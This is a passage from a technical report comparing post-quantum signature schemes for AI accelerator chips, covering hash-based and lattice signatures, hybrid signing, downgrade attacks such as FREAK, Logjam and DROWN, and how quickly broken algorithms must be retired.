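XMSS, which is closely related to LMS and covered by the same standard, has signatures of 2,500 to 2,820 bytes with 256-bit hashes. ECDSA has by far the smallest signatures of the five, but it is the only one that Shor's algorithm breaks. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST's transition report, IR 8547, deprecates ECDSA at all approved key sizes after 2030.

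FN-DSA's signatures are less than a third the size of ML-DSA's. But its signer has to draw random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution with great precision, usually in floating-point arithmetic, and small variations in timing or power can reveal the private key. Like ML-DSA, it relies on structured lattices, so it would be a poor backup. It is also unclear whether NIST has standardised it. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* calls it already standardised, but on 30 November 2026 CIRG named only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current structured-lattice standards.

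In December 2025, Heiser asked other cryptographers on NIST's mailing list what the backup strategy was (*Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, 2025). John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson replied that only ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, XMSS and LMS were safe options for anyone who had to meet government deadlines between 2030 and 2035. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare called SLH-DSA "a very conservative choice" for those who can accept its size and speed. All of Mattsson's options except ML-DSA are hash-based. November's attack on structured lattices gives more reason to use hash-based schemes, but the way they work imposes unusual limits.

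### How a hash-based signature works

LMS builds signatures from hash chains, which anyone can run forwards but nobody can run backwards. With Caliptra's settings, the signer prepares a one-time key by picking 51 secret numbers and hashing each one 15 times. The ends of these 51 chains form the public half of the key. Signing and checking then take five steps:

1. The signer hashes the message together with a fresh random value and splits the 192-bit result into 48 digits, each from 0 to 15.
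2. The signer adds up 15 − *d* over all 48 digits *d* and writes this checksum as three more digits.
3. For each of the 51 digits, the signer takes the matching secret *x*, hashes it *d* times and publishes the result, *r* = H^*d*(*x*).
4. The verifier, who can compute the same digits from the message, hashes each *r* another 15 − *d* times.
5. If every chain arrives at its public end, H^15(*x*), the signature is valid.

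The checksum is needed because anyone can hash forwards. A forger who sees the published value for the digit 4 can hash it once to get the value for 5. But raising a message digit lowers the checksum, so at least one checksum digit has to fall, and the forger would have to invert the hash to get the value for that lower digit.

This key can sign only one message. To sign more, the LMS signer prepares 32,768 one-time keys and combines their hashes in pairs, as in the archive's hash trees, until one root remains, which is the long-term public key. Each signature includes the 15 neighbouring hashes that connect its one-time key to the root. These hashes, the 51 chain values and one random value take 24 bytes each, and 12 bytes of labels bring the signature to 1,620 bytes.

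### Why reusing a one-time key is fatal

Suppose the signer uses the same one-time key for two messages, and one chain signs the digit 9 in the first and 4 in the second. The forger has the chain's value after four hashes and can compute the value for any digit from 4 to 15. The same happens on the other chains, including the three for the checksum, so the forger only needs a message whose digits are each at least as high as the lower of the two already signed on the same chain.

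The forger can try the same malicious firmware with different random values until the digits fit. By a rough calculation, this takes about 2^45 attempts at Caliptra's settings, which a graphics processor trying ten billion hashes a second would finish in about an hour. Without the reuse, the forger would need around 2^192 attempts. In 2016, Leon Groot Bruinderink and Andreas Hülsing concluded that typical settings of this kind of scheme offer no reasonable security after a single reuse.

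Reuse can easily happen by accident. An operator may restore a signing server from a backup with an old counter, two servers may share a key, or the power may fail after the server has signed but before it has saved the new count. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the draft of IR 8547, therefore describes these schemes as not intended for general use.

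A chip manufacturer can manage the risk because it signs perhaps one firmware release a week, in a guarded room, and can check each signature against a written ledger. NIST's standard also requires the manufacturer to keep the private key in hardware that never exports it.

A chip that signs its own reports is in a much worse position. Fuses are the only permanent memory Caliptra can write to. Counting 2,922 daily reports in them would take 2,922 bits, but its firmware-version field has only 128. The chip could store the count in ordinary flash memory next to it, but the owner could restore an earlier count, make the chip sign twice with one key and then forge its reports. A chip that reported every five minutes would also use up its 32,768 one-time keys in 114 days.

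SLH-DSA removes the counter by using so many keys that the signer can pick one at random. The 256s version has 2^64 of them. Nobody could compute a tree that large, so the signer arranges it in eight layers of small trees and generates only the ones it needs from a secret seed. A key in each layer signs the root of a tree in the layer below. The keys that sign messages can each safely sign a few, so the signer can occasionally pick the same one twice.

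This design makes signatures large and signing slow. An SLH-DSA-256s signature consists of 931 values of 32 bytes each, and signing requires rebuilding eight small trees and another set of trees at the bottom. If Caliptra's hash circuit took 100 clock cycles per hash, one signature would take about 0.8 seconds, compared with less than a millisecond for ML-DSA. That would still be fast enough for a chip that reports once a day.

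### What the signatures cost to store

The example fleet of one million chips signs 365 million reports a year. The table shows how much space the signatures take up, excluding the reports and certificates.

| Scheme | Bytes per signature | One year | Eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 35 GB | 0.28 TB |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,280 | 467 GB | 3.7 TB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 1.7 TB | 13.5 TB |
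| ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA P-384 | 4,723 | 1.7 TB | 13.8 TB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 29,792 | 10.9 TB | 87 TB |

Even SLH-DSA's 87 terabytes would fit on a few large hard disks, which would cost very little for a fleet of a million accelerators. Storage is therefore a weak reason to avoid any of these schemes. It is also a weak reason not to sign every report twice, since adding an ECDSA signature to an ML-DSA one increases the total by two per cent.

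### The case for signing twice

A signature like Caliptra's, in which both schemes must verify, guards against a mathematical break in one of them, which is why CIRG encourages such combinations. It also protects against bugs. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, June 2026) examines how small mistakes in signing software can expose ML-DSA's private key.

An ML-DSA signer has a secret polynomial *s* and draws a fresh random polynomial *y* for every signature. It publishes

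*z* = *cs* + *y*,

where *c* is a public polynomial that depends on the message. (The smallest version of ML-DSA does this with four secret polynomials at once.) The random *y* hides *cs*, and therefore hides the secret. In 2018 the designers of Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, announced that their official software had used each random number twice, for two neighbouring coefficients of *y*. Subtracting one neighbour from the other then cancels *y*:

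*z*(2*j*) − *z*(2*j*+1) = (*cs*)(2*j*) − (*cs*)(2*j*+1).

Only the coefficients of *s* are secret in this equation. Each polynomial has 256 coefficients, and each signature gives 128 equations about them, so two signatures give as many equations as there are unknowns. Bernstein put the same mistake into software for the current standard. Given the public key and two signatures, his attack program took one second on one laptop core to compute a key that could sign anything.

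A programmer can make this mistake by copying a line of code and forgetting to change one index. The faulty software still produces valid signatures and passes typical tests. Sony exposed the PlayStation 3's signing key by using the same random number for every signature. Bernstein recreated this error in ML-DSA too, and the attack again took one second, after a few signatures.

Bernstein planted both bugs himself, and he counts none of the flaws that others have reported in software for the final standard as severe. In 2026, Nadim Kobeissi announced two such flaws in a library that its makers had advertised as formally verified, but neither flaw let anyone sign a new message. Older software gives more cause for concern. Bernstein cites a study of 312 vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries, which found that flaws stayed exploitable for an average of 5.13 years in the three libraries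 with enough data.

He then estimates how many keys attackers will be able to break in each year from 2027 to 2039. His main conclusion is that double signing with ML-DSA and an elliptic-curve scheme will leave far fewer breakable keys than ML-DSA alone, even for some years after the first quantum attack. The exact numbers depend on uncertain bug rates, but the direction is hard to dispute because an attacker has to break both signatures. The argument is even stronger for a chip than for ordinary software, because a flaw in boot code or in a circuit like Adams Bridge would remain exploitable until the last chip was retired.

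### The case against

Opponents object mainly to complexity. Two schemes mean two sets of keys, two pieces of code and more ways to combine them wrongly. A flaw in the code that reads either signature could let an attacker take over the chip before the check finishes, and a manufacturer that lost either private key could no longer sign firmware. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, a document from the internet standards body IETF, warns that hybrid signatures are "subtle to design and implement". An attacker could, for example, strip off one signature and present the other to a verifier that accepts it alone.

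Even an intact pair is vulnerable if neither signature covers the other, because anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one on the same message. The faulty EdDSA library had the same problem. *Hybrid Digital Signatures with Strong Unforgeability* (Prabel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the second signature cover both the message and the first signature, so that altering the ECDSA part invalidates the ML-DSA part.

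The other objection is that users would have to migrate twice, first from the old scheme to a composite signature, which packages two signatures as one, and later to the post-quantum scheme alone. IETF's *PQC Signature Migration Guidance* (2025) lists this among the disadvantages of composites. The US National Security Agency also expects hybrids to add complexity and a later transition. It says it is confident in its chosen post-quantum algorithms and does not require hybrids for security in national security systems. Bernstein quotes another advocate of ML-DSA alone, who says that hybrid authentication "will only slow us down".

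A second migration should worry the people who run verifiers and issue certificates, because they would have to change formats twice. It matters much less for boot code like Caliptra's, which can never drop its ECDSA check and so has no second migration to make.

Verifiers can keep live checks safe by dropping a signature scheme before it breaks, but this doesn't work for a chip whose boot code nobody can update. Moody and colleagues' draft makes an exception for such devices, saying that manufacturers should design them to require quantum-resistant signatures if they may still be in use when large quantum computers arrive.

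### What government agencies advise

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, recommends using ML-DSA only in combination with a classical scheme such as ECDSA, but considers hash-based signatures mature enough to use alone. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gave similar advice in position papers of 2022 and 2023. It strongly encouraged these hybrids for the first years of the transition, exempted hash-based signatures, and expected that hybrids could become optional after about 2030.

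In its 2024 draft, NIST leaves each user to decide whether the added security of a dual signature is worth the cost and engineering effort. The draft allows dual signatures if at least one of the schemes is NIST-approved, and requires the verifier to check every component successfully. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), keeps a section on hybrid signatures. In *What NIST’s Post-Quantum Cryptography Plan Means For Companies And Their Suppliers*, Swayne (2026) lists added complexity and a possible second migration among the points organisations should take from it.

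The German and French exemption and the American preference both allow a manufacturer to protect firmware with a hash-based signature alone, since the NSA's suite includes LMS and XMSS for that purpose. The agencies differ over ML-DSA, which the NSA trusts on its own and the BSI doesn't. This advice was written before November's attack on structured lattices, though it may have been revised since, and the attack strengthens the case for the European position.

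A manufacturer that sells to the US government has less choice of signature scheme. According to Encryption Consulting, the NSA's suite will be mandatory for signing firmware by 2030. The suite leaves out SLH-DSA, so a chip meant for national security systems could not rely on that scheme.

### What two prototypes measured

The chip maker Espressif describes its test of a two-signature boot on an inexpensive microcontroller in *Hybrid Secure Boot with Post-Quantum Verification on ESP32-Class Targets*. The bootloader checks an ML-DSA-65 signature, then an ECDSA signature, and starts the application only if both are valid. The ML-DSA signature covers the application and the ECDSA signature together, much as Prabel and colleagues recommend.

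On a chip running at 80 megahertz, the ML-DSA check takes about 68 milliseconds in software, and the ECDSA check takes about 7 milliseconds with hardware support. The signature data takes up 12 kilobytes of storage, most of it padding and keys, and the check needs up to 72 kilobytes of temporary memory. An AI accelerator that costs thousands of times as much as that chip could easily meet these requirements.

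The prototype has a serious gap at the first step, where the chip's read-only boot code still checks only an ECDSA signature on the bootloader. A forger who had broken ECDSA could replace the bootloader with one that skipped the ML-DSA check, and no later check could be trusted. Caliptra's boot code avoids this by checking both signatures itself. Espressif calls its work a research prototype and sensibly explains that it kept ECDSA because engineers have tested ML-DSA boot code much less thoroughly.

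In *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*, Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy of the Polytechnic University of Turin tested attestation with post-quantum signatures by adding ML-DSA-87 to Keylime, a widely used open-source attestation program. They used a software TPM, because no commercial TPM chip offered post-quantum signatures, and ran it on an emulated Arm board.

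| Scheme | Signature size | Time to produce a signed report |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 0.72 seconds |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 0.28 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 0.72 seconds |

Their conclusion that ML-DSA adds no overhead holds against RSA but not ECDSA, since the ML-DSA report took about 2.6 times as long as the ECDSA one. The tests ran in emulation, so the absolute times are a poor guide to real hardware. Still, even 0.72 seconds is negligible for a daily report, and the experiment shows that an existing attestation system can switch to ML-DSA without being redesigned.

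### Matching schemes to jobs

The best scheme for each job depends mainly on how many signatures the job needs, who makes them and whether anyone can change the code that checks them. The signature counts below are for the example fleet over eight years.

| Job | Signatures | Suitable schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | About 420, at one release a week | LMS, with ML-DSA or ECDSA |
| Endorsements of device keys | 1 million | SLH-DSA, with ML-DSA |
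| Attestations | 2.9 billion | ML-DSA, with ECDSA |
| Updates to the chip's rules | A few dozen per signer | LMS or SLH-DSA |
| Three-month licences | 32 million per signer | SLH-DSA or ML-DSA |
| Timestamps on the archive's daily roots | 2,922 | SLH-DSA |

LMS suits firmware because its security relies only on a hash function, which the boot code already has to trust. A second signature is still worth having, because it would protect the fleet if the manufacturer accidentally reused a one-time key. In Caliptra, a manufacturer that chooses LMS has to use ECDSA as the second signature, and that protection would end once a quantum computer could break ECDSA. A new design could pair LMS with ML-DSA instead and keep the protection for the chip's whole life.

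Endorsements last as long as anyone consults the chip's reports, which favours the most conservative scheme, SLH-DSA. A million SLH-DSA signatures take up 30 gigabytes, and a dozen processor cores could make them all in a day at one second per signature. LMS would be riskier because several production lines might sign at once and would have to coordinate their counters.

Per-chip licences require far more signatures than updates. One update serves the whole fleet, so an authority could sign every update from a single LMS tree. But if each of a million chips needs its own licence every three months, the authority must sign a million licences each time. One round would nearly exhaust 32 trees of Caliptra's size, which together hold 1,048,576 one-time keys. SLH-DSA has no such limit, and the chip needs only about 4,400 hashes to check a licence.

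One SLH-DSA timestamp signature a day would total 87 megabytes over eight years. The authority signs so rarely that it can use the largest signatures. It would need to renew them only if the hash function weakened, and then it would have to rebuild the trees anyway.

Attestation is the hardest case. ML-DSA is the practical choice because the chip has to sign often, keep no counter and protect its key in a dedicated circuit. Adding ECDSA protects against bugs while the new circuits are least tested, but once quantum computers can break ECDSA, the reports will depend on structured lattices alone. To prepare for that, a manufacturer could leave enough memory to run SLH-DSA in updatable firmware and let the chip's hash circuit work on secrets that stay inside the key vault. The chip could then fall back on SLH-DSA, which needs no new mathematics, though each report would take about a second to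 sign.

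## How can supporting several algorithms make a chip less secure?

A chip with a spare signature scheme can keep working after its main scheme breaks. But as long as the chip or its verifier accepts a signature from either scheme, a forger can choose which one to break. In a downgrade attack, an attacker makes a system use a weaker algorithm or version than its honest parties would have chosen. The best evidence about such attacks comes from the web, where researchers announced three large ones in 2015 and 2016. All three relied on options that had been obsolete for at least fifteen years.

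### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, whose early versions were called SSL. Each connection begins with a handshake. The browser lists the combinations of algorithms it supports, known as cipher suites, and the server picks one. The two then agree on a secret, from which they compute the keys for that session. Each sends the other a check value, computed with those keys over all the messages so far. If someone altered the browser's list on the way, the check values should not match.

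American export rules restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, so SSL and early TLS included deliberately weak "export" suites with keys of at most 512 bits. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 deprecated the suites, but the code remained in many products. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe how it led to the attack called FREAK:

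1. A browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption. An attacker between the browser and the server changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, signed with its full-length key.
3. The attacker tells the browser that the server chose ordinary RSA, and passes on the short key. Ordinary RSA never involves such a message, so the browser should stop, but a bug makes it accept the key.
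4. The browser encrypts its secret with the short key. The attacker has already factored that key, so they can read the secret, compute the session keys and forge the final check value.

Factoring a 512-bit key took hours, but many servers kept the same short key for days. Mainstream browsers had stopped offering export suites, but attackers could still exploit them because their software contained the code to process an export key.

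The Logjam attack worked without a bug in the browser. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, in which two parties use a large prime number to agree on a secret over an open line. The export version uses a 512-bit prime. The server signs the prime, but the signature does not cover the name of the chosen cipher suite (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). An attacker could therefore request the export version, relabel the server's answer as the ordinary version and pass it to the browser with a valid signature.

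The attacker then had to solve a hard mathematical problem before the browser timed out. Most of that work depends only on the prime, so the attacker could do it in advance. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on each of two primes, after which they could break a single connection in about 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable sites, 92 per cent used one of those two primes.

The DROWN attack showed that support for an old protocol can endanger users who never use it. SSL 2.0 dates from the 1990s, and its critics expected their attacks to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. Twenty years after those attacks, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) found in *DROWN* that 17 per cent of web servers with encryption still accepted SSL 2.0. An attacker records modern TLS connections in which browsers have encrypted their secrets with the server's RSA key. The attacker then sends altered copies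 of the encrypted secrets to any server that uses the same key and accepts SSL 2.0. The replies show whether each copy decrypts to something in the right format, and after about 40,000 attempts the attacker can work out one of the original secrets. The computation took under eight hours and cost $440.

The number of vulnerable servers was twice the number that accepted SSL 2.0, because many servers that did not accept it shared keys with a server or service that did. A variant of the attack let someone impersonate a server indefinitely under QUIC, a newer protocol, which is the more worrying result for attestation.

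The table gives the share of servers open to each attack. For FREAK, a victim also needed a browser with the bug.

| Attack | What had stayed in place | All encrypted web servers | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | Encrypted sites among the top million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 512-bit RSA | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam (2015) | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | – | 3.4% | 8.4% |
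| DROWN (2016) | SSL 2.0 | 33% | 22% | – |

The FREAK figures come from the daily scans of Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who began on the day of the announcement.

Operators gained little from keeping these options, but removing them carried a visible risk. Barker and colleagues note that administrators hesitate to disable an old algorithm because they might cut off someone who still needs it, and that nobody has complete information about who does. A regulator with a few thousand old accelerators registered would face the same choice.

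### What downgrade resilience means

A protocol can support weak options and still resist downgrades. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) defines what this requires. Each party starts with a fixed configuration, which lists the modes it accepts in order of preference. Without interference, two configurations lead to one particular mode. The protocol is downgrade secure for that pair of configurations if the parties can finish only in that mode, whatever an attacker does to their messages.

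Their introductory example fails this test. Alice sends Bob a list containing a strong option and a weak one, and an attacker deletes the strong option. Bob sees only the weak option, so he picks it and signs his choice. Alice receives a valid signature on an option she offered, and neither of them can tell that the list was changed in transit. To fix this, Alice signs the list she sent, and Bob signs the list he received together with his choice.

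The definition has two useful consequences. If one party refuses a weak mode, an attacker cannot force the two to use it, so a careful party can protect a careless one. And if the protocol is downgrade secure, supporting a weak mode does no harm as long as the two parties would never choose it without an attacker's interference.

However, both results depend on something strong, usually a signature, to protect the negotiation. Bhargavan and colleagues prove that SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers, is downgrade secure, but only for a party that accepts no weak signature algorithm. They add that if both parties enable an entirely insecure mode, no sound cryptographic method can keep an attacker from forcing it on them. Versions of TLS up to 1.2 are not downgrade secure in general, partly because the final check values depend on the same secret that a weak suite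 exposes.

Downgrade attacks are especially serious for attestation, because the signature algorithm is itself being negotiated. Suppose a chip and a verifier both support ML-DSA and ECDSA, and the chip signs a transcript of the negotiation. A forger who has recovered the chip's ECDSA key can delete ML-DSA from the list of supported algorithms and sign the altered transcript with ECDSA, and the verifier will not detect the change. Signing the transcript still protects other choices, such as the hash function or the protocol version, but only while the signature scheme remains unbroken.

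Only the party that checks a signature can refuse a broken scheme. If a chip stops signing with ECDSA but a verifier still accepts its old ECDSA certificate, a forger who can break ECDSA can answer in the chip's place. The verifier checks attestations and is easy to update, but the chip checks firmware, licences and updates, and nobody can change its boot code.

### How an owner could downgrade an attestation

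Every message between a chip and its verifier passes through the chip owner's computers and network. The owner is therefore already between the two, whereas an attacker on the web has to get between the browser and the server.

If the chip does not sign the list of algorithms it receives, the owner can benefit from a downgrade even before anyone has broken the weaker algorithm. The owner deletes ML-DSA from the verifier's request, and the chip sends a truthful report signed only with ECDSA. The verifier can still rely on that signature when the report arrives, but the archived report has no other signature. Unless someone timestamps it before ECDSA is broken, the owner can later replace it with a forgery or claim that the original was forged.

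SPDM, the standard for device attestation, begins by negotiating versions, capabilities and algorithms, and the device signs a transcript when it sets up a session with a certificate. Supporting several modes still created a vulnerability. SPDM 1.2 can set up a secure session with certificates, with public keys exchanged in advance, or with a secret that the parties already share. Earlier work had proved the main security properties of each mode separately, but Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) analysed the modes together in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* and found a critical attack. An attacker with no secrets starts a session in the certificate mode, then sends the closing message of the shared-secret mode. The device accepts the switch and concludes that the attacker knows the shared secret.

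The attack let an outsider pose as a trusted partner of the device, though it did not forge the device's own measurements. The flaw was in a protocol that Cremers and colleagues describe as a cornerstone of confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100. The standard's developers have since corrected both the text and the reference software. The attack resembles FREAK, in which the browser also accepted a message that belonged to a different mode. Each additional algorithm or mode multiplies the combinations engineers must examine, and a proof about one mode may not hold once the others are present.

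An old certificate root can undermine even a modern signature. A verifier might trust a manufacturer's new ML-DSA root for chips sold from 2027 onwards and its ECDSA root for earlier ones. A forger who breaks the ECDSA root could then generate an ML-DSA key pair on a laptop and use the old root to sign an endorsement for the public key. The laptop's reports would carry valid ML-DSA signatures, and the only weak signature would be the ECDSA one at the top of the certificate chain. The verifier could require ML-DSA endorsements for ML-DSA keys, but the forger could then present the laptop as an older chip.

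As in DROWN, the old option harms honest new devices even though they never use it. Barker and colleagues observe that people often expect the signature on a root certificate to last for decades, and that dropping its algorithm means rejecting every certificate beneath it. In a governed fleet, that would exclude all the older chips at once.

An attacker can get the same result by rolling firmware back to an earlier version. *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, a 2019 study of AMD's Naples server processors, demonstrated the danger. According to its abstract, as reproduced by Firmware Security, the researchers extracted keys that were unique to each processor and fundamental to its attestation. AMD had already fixed the underlying faults, but the processors still accepted earlier firmware. A dishonest cloud company could therefore reinstall a faulty version, extract the key and bypass the protection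 completely. Returning to the corrected firmware would not help if the same key remained valid, since the company would still have a copy. According to AMD, its later SEV-SNP design records a committed firmware version and prevents rollback to anything earlier.

Rollback can also re-enable an algorithm that the manufacturer has retired. If an update makes chips reject licences signed with ECDSA, an owner who can reinstall the previous version can make a chip accept them again. To retire an algorithm, the manufacturer must therefore also prevent chips from running older versions that accept it.

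The simplest way to make a downgrade attack possible is to accept either of two signatures when the design needs both. If boot code accepts firmware with either a valid ECDSA signature or a valid ML-DSA signature, an attacker needs to forge only one of them. Caliptra's boot code uses the same two algorithms but requires both signatures, so an attacker would have to forge both. Engineers have a good reason to accept either signature during a transition, because some licences or updates will carry only the old one and others only the new one.

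Petrie and Aarne's *k*-of-*n* rule for updates protects against a broken algorithm only if fewer than *k* signers use that algorithm. If the rule requires three signatures out of five, and three of the five parties use ECDSA, a forger who can break ECDSA keys can produce all three required signatures.

### The odds with one, two and three algorithms

The difference between "or" and "and" is easy to calculate. Assume that each algorithm has a 10 per cent chance of breaking during a chip's eight-year life, and that the breaks are independent. Nobody knows the true figure, but 10 per cent makes the comparison clear. A chip with one algorithm fails with a probability of 10 per cent. A chip that accepts a signature from any of three fails if at least one of them breaks:

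1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1 per cent.

A chip that requires valid signatures from both of two algorithms fails only if both break:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent.

Adding two algorithms as alternatives nearly triples the risk, while adding one as a further requirement cuts it to a tenth. These figures assume that nobody retires a broken algorithm.

Assuming that both algorithms are equally likely to break understates the risk to a chip that still accepts ECDSA. If ECDSA had a 50 per cent chance of breaking over the period and ML-DSA an independent 10 per cent chance, a chip that accepted either would have a 55 per cent chance of failing, and one that required both would have a 5 per cent chance. So requiring a second algorithm can halve the risk of relying on one alone, even if the second is as likely as not to break.

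Independence matters more, because the 1 per cent figure depends on it entirely. Suppose there is a probability *c* that a single discovery breaks every algorithm on the chip. To keep each algorithm's total risk at 10 per cent, let each also break separately with probability *q* = (0.1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The chance of losing both of two algorithms is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*².

| Chance of a shared break | Both of two required | Any of three accepted |
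|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 25.6% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 24.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A chance of only 2 per cent that the algorithms share a weakness nearly triples the risk for the chip that requires both signatures. At 5 per cent, adding the second signature only about halves the risk of relying on one. For the chip that accepts any of three, a shared weakness slightly lowers the total risk because the breaks tend to coincide, but that also makes the algorithms less useful as spares for one another.

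Some shared weaknesses are obvious from the mathematics, as with ML-DSA and FN-DSA or with RSA and ECDSA. Others lie in components that designers rarely count as algorithms. Two signature schemes on one chip may use the same hash function, the same random number source or the same faulty code for reading certificates. The Logjam attack exploited a shared component of this kind. Thousands of unrelated websites had chosen the same prime, so one week of computation endangered most of them. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a similar computation for a single 1,024-bit prime, plausibly within a state's means, would allow eavesdropping on 18 per cent of popular encrypted sites.

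Combining two algorithms of similar design also helps less than it appears to. Barker and colleagues mention that TLS 1.0 derived its keys from a mixture of MD5 and SHA-1. The collision attacks of 2004 and 2005 did not threaten that use, but if a pair of signatures had relied on those two functions, both signatures would have weakened within about a year of each other. Elliptic-curve and lattice schemes have less in common, as do lattice and hash-based schemes.

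### How quickly an algorithm must retire

The calculation so far leaves out an agile chip's ability to drop a broken algorithm. A fairer measure is exposure, the expected length of time that a forger can use a broken algorithm against the chip.

A chip with one fixed algorithm and a service life of *T* years stays vulnerable for *T*/2 years on average if the algorithm breaks, assuming the break is equally likely to come at any moment in that life. For an eight-year life, that is four years. If the probability *p* of a break is 10 per cent, the expected exposure is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 years, or 146 days.

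Now take a chip that accepts any of *k* algorithms and retires each one *w* years after it breaks. Its expected exposure is roughly *k* × *p* × *w*. The agile chip is therefore better off when

*k* × *p* × *w* < *p* × *T*/2, or *w* < *T*/(2*k*).

The probability *p* cancels out, so the comparison holds whether breaks are likely or rare. For an eight-year life, the limit is 8/6, or about 1.3 years, with three algorithms and two years with two algorithms.

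| Design | Expected exposure over eight years |
|---|---|
| One fixed algorithm | 146 days |
| Any of three, never retired | 438 days |
| Any of three, each retired 16 months after its break | 146 days |
| Any of three, each retired after six months | 55 days |
| Any of three, each retired after one month | 9 days |
| Both of two required, neither ever retired | 10 days |

The last two rows support requiring two signatures. An agile chip with three alternatives has to retire a broken algorithm within about a month to match a fixed chip that requires signatures from two independent algorithms. If the two algorithms have a 2 per cent chance of a shared break, the fixed chip's exposure rises to about 36 days, which is still less than the agile chip's exposure when retirement takes six months. A designer can also require two signatures and keep the ability to replace either algorithm.

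The formula for *w* counts time twice when the exposure from two broken algorithms overlaps, and it ignores that a break near the end of a chip's life leaves less than *w* years to run. Both errors make the agile chip look worse than it is, and correcting the second raises the limit from 1.3 to about 1.5 years. The formula also assumes that breaks are equally likely at any time, although quantum computers make later breaks of ECDSA more likely than early ones. Later breaks shorten the fixed chip's exposure, which tightens the limit.

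The formula also assumes that all the algorithms are equally risky. If the fixed chip's algorithm has a 10 per cent risk, and the agile chip accepts two algorithms with that risk and a third with a 50 per cent risk, the limit falls to about seven months. Adding an old algorithm for compatibility therefore leaves much less time to retire it. The formula also leaves out the option of shutting out the fixed chips after a break. A verifier could do that for attestation, which would end the exposure but remove a million accelerators from the system.

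The assumption about when *w* begins is the most likely to mislead. *w* starts when an attacker finds the break, which may be long before anyone publishes it, and ends only when the last relevant chip or verifier stops accepting the algorithm. If a state kept a break secret for 16 months, that would use up the whole allowance for three algorithms before the manufacturer began to respond.

The public record supports Barker and colleagues' claim that algorithms rarely fail without warning, but warnings have not led to prompt retirement. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and 16 years later a quarter of encrypted web servers still offered such keys. The delay was at least 20 years for SSL 2.0.

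Publicity can shorten the last stage. Durumeric and colleagues found that the share of trusted servers vulnerable to FREAK fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent in the week after the announcement. Among the top million sites, however, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent, even though their operators needed only to change a setting. Owners of governed chips may have less reason to hurry, since some would benefit from the forgeries.

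The flaw in Infineon's RSA keys is a closer comparison because it affected chips. Estonia suspended its cards about nine months after Infineon learned of the flaw, within the 16-month limit. But an attacker who had found the flaw in 2013 would have had about four years before the suspension, three times the limit.

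## How can a chip accept new algorithms and refuse old ones for good?

A chip that accepts any of three algorithms has about 16 months to drop a broken one before it becomes less safe than a chip that accepts only one. Adding a replacement is usually easier than removing the old algorithm. Engineers can then make chips and verifiers refuse the old algorithm in several ways, which differ mainly in cost and in who can undo them.

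### One fixed suite per version

WireGuard is a program of fewer than 4,000 lines of code that encrypts traffic between computers. In *WireGuard*, Donenfeld (2017) explains that he deliberately left out any choice of algorithms. Each version has one elliptic curve, one cipher and one hash function, and if any of them is broken, everyone has to update. Two computers running the same version have no algorithms to negotiate, so an attacker has no list of options to tamper with.

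Each connection begins by hashing one text that contains "v1" and another that names the algorithms, so nobody can pass off one version as another. Computers that start from different texts compute different keys and cannot connect. Donenfeld (2018) described this on the Linux kernel's mailing list after a developer, James Bottomley, asked him to plan for a "crypto failure day". Bottomley feared that the developers would then have to cut off everyone with the old version or hurriedly add support for a second one. Donenfeld replied that every message starts with a type number, so a new version could use new numbers and run alongside the old one.

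Running both the old and new versions brings back the original weakness, because an attacker can use the weaker one. *Cipher Agility*, a 2017 message on the WireGuard mailing list, therefore recommends keeping insecure machines off secure networks.

### Why protocol designers disagree

ImperialViolet's *Cryptographic Agility* (2016), the notes for a talk by Adam Langley of Google, argues against supporting many algorithms. By then TLS had 25 ciphers and modes, only nine of them in active use. One popular cryptographic library needed 27,000 lines of scripts to run just one of them fast on different processors. More options mean more code and more combinations, with fewer experts to examine each. Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2019) blames this kind of choice for commercial VPN providers' accidental use of Blowfish, an outdated cipher.

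Langley also complains that unused flexibility stops working. In TLS, the browser states the highest version it supports, and the server should answer with the lower of that and its own highest version. Many servers instead returned an error when they saw a version number they didn't recognise. Nobody noticed the fault until browsers tried to introduce a new version, and browsers then spent about 15 years working around it. He recommends that designers "have one joint and keep it well oiled", and offer one algorithm, or perhaps two.

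SPDM, the standard for device attestation, supports many algorithms. In SANBlaze's *SPDM V1 4*, a test script for version 1.4, a single request offers 12 older signature options, seven hash functions and at least 11 post-quantum options. The older signatures and the hash functions alone make 84 possible pairs.

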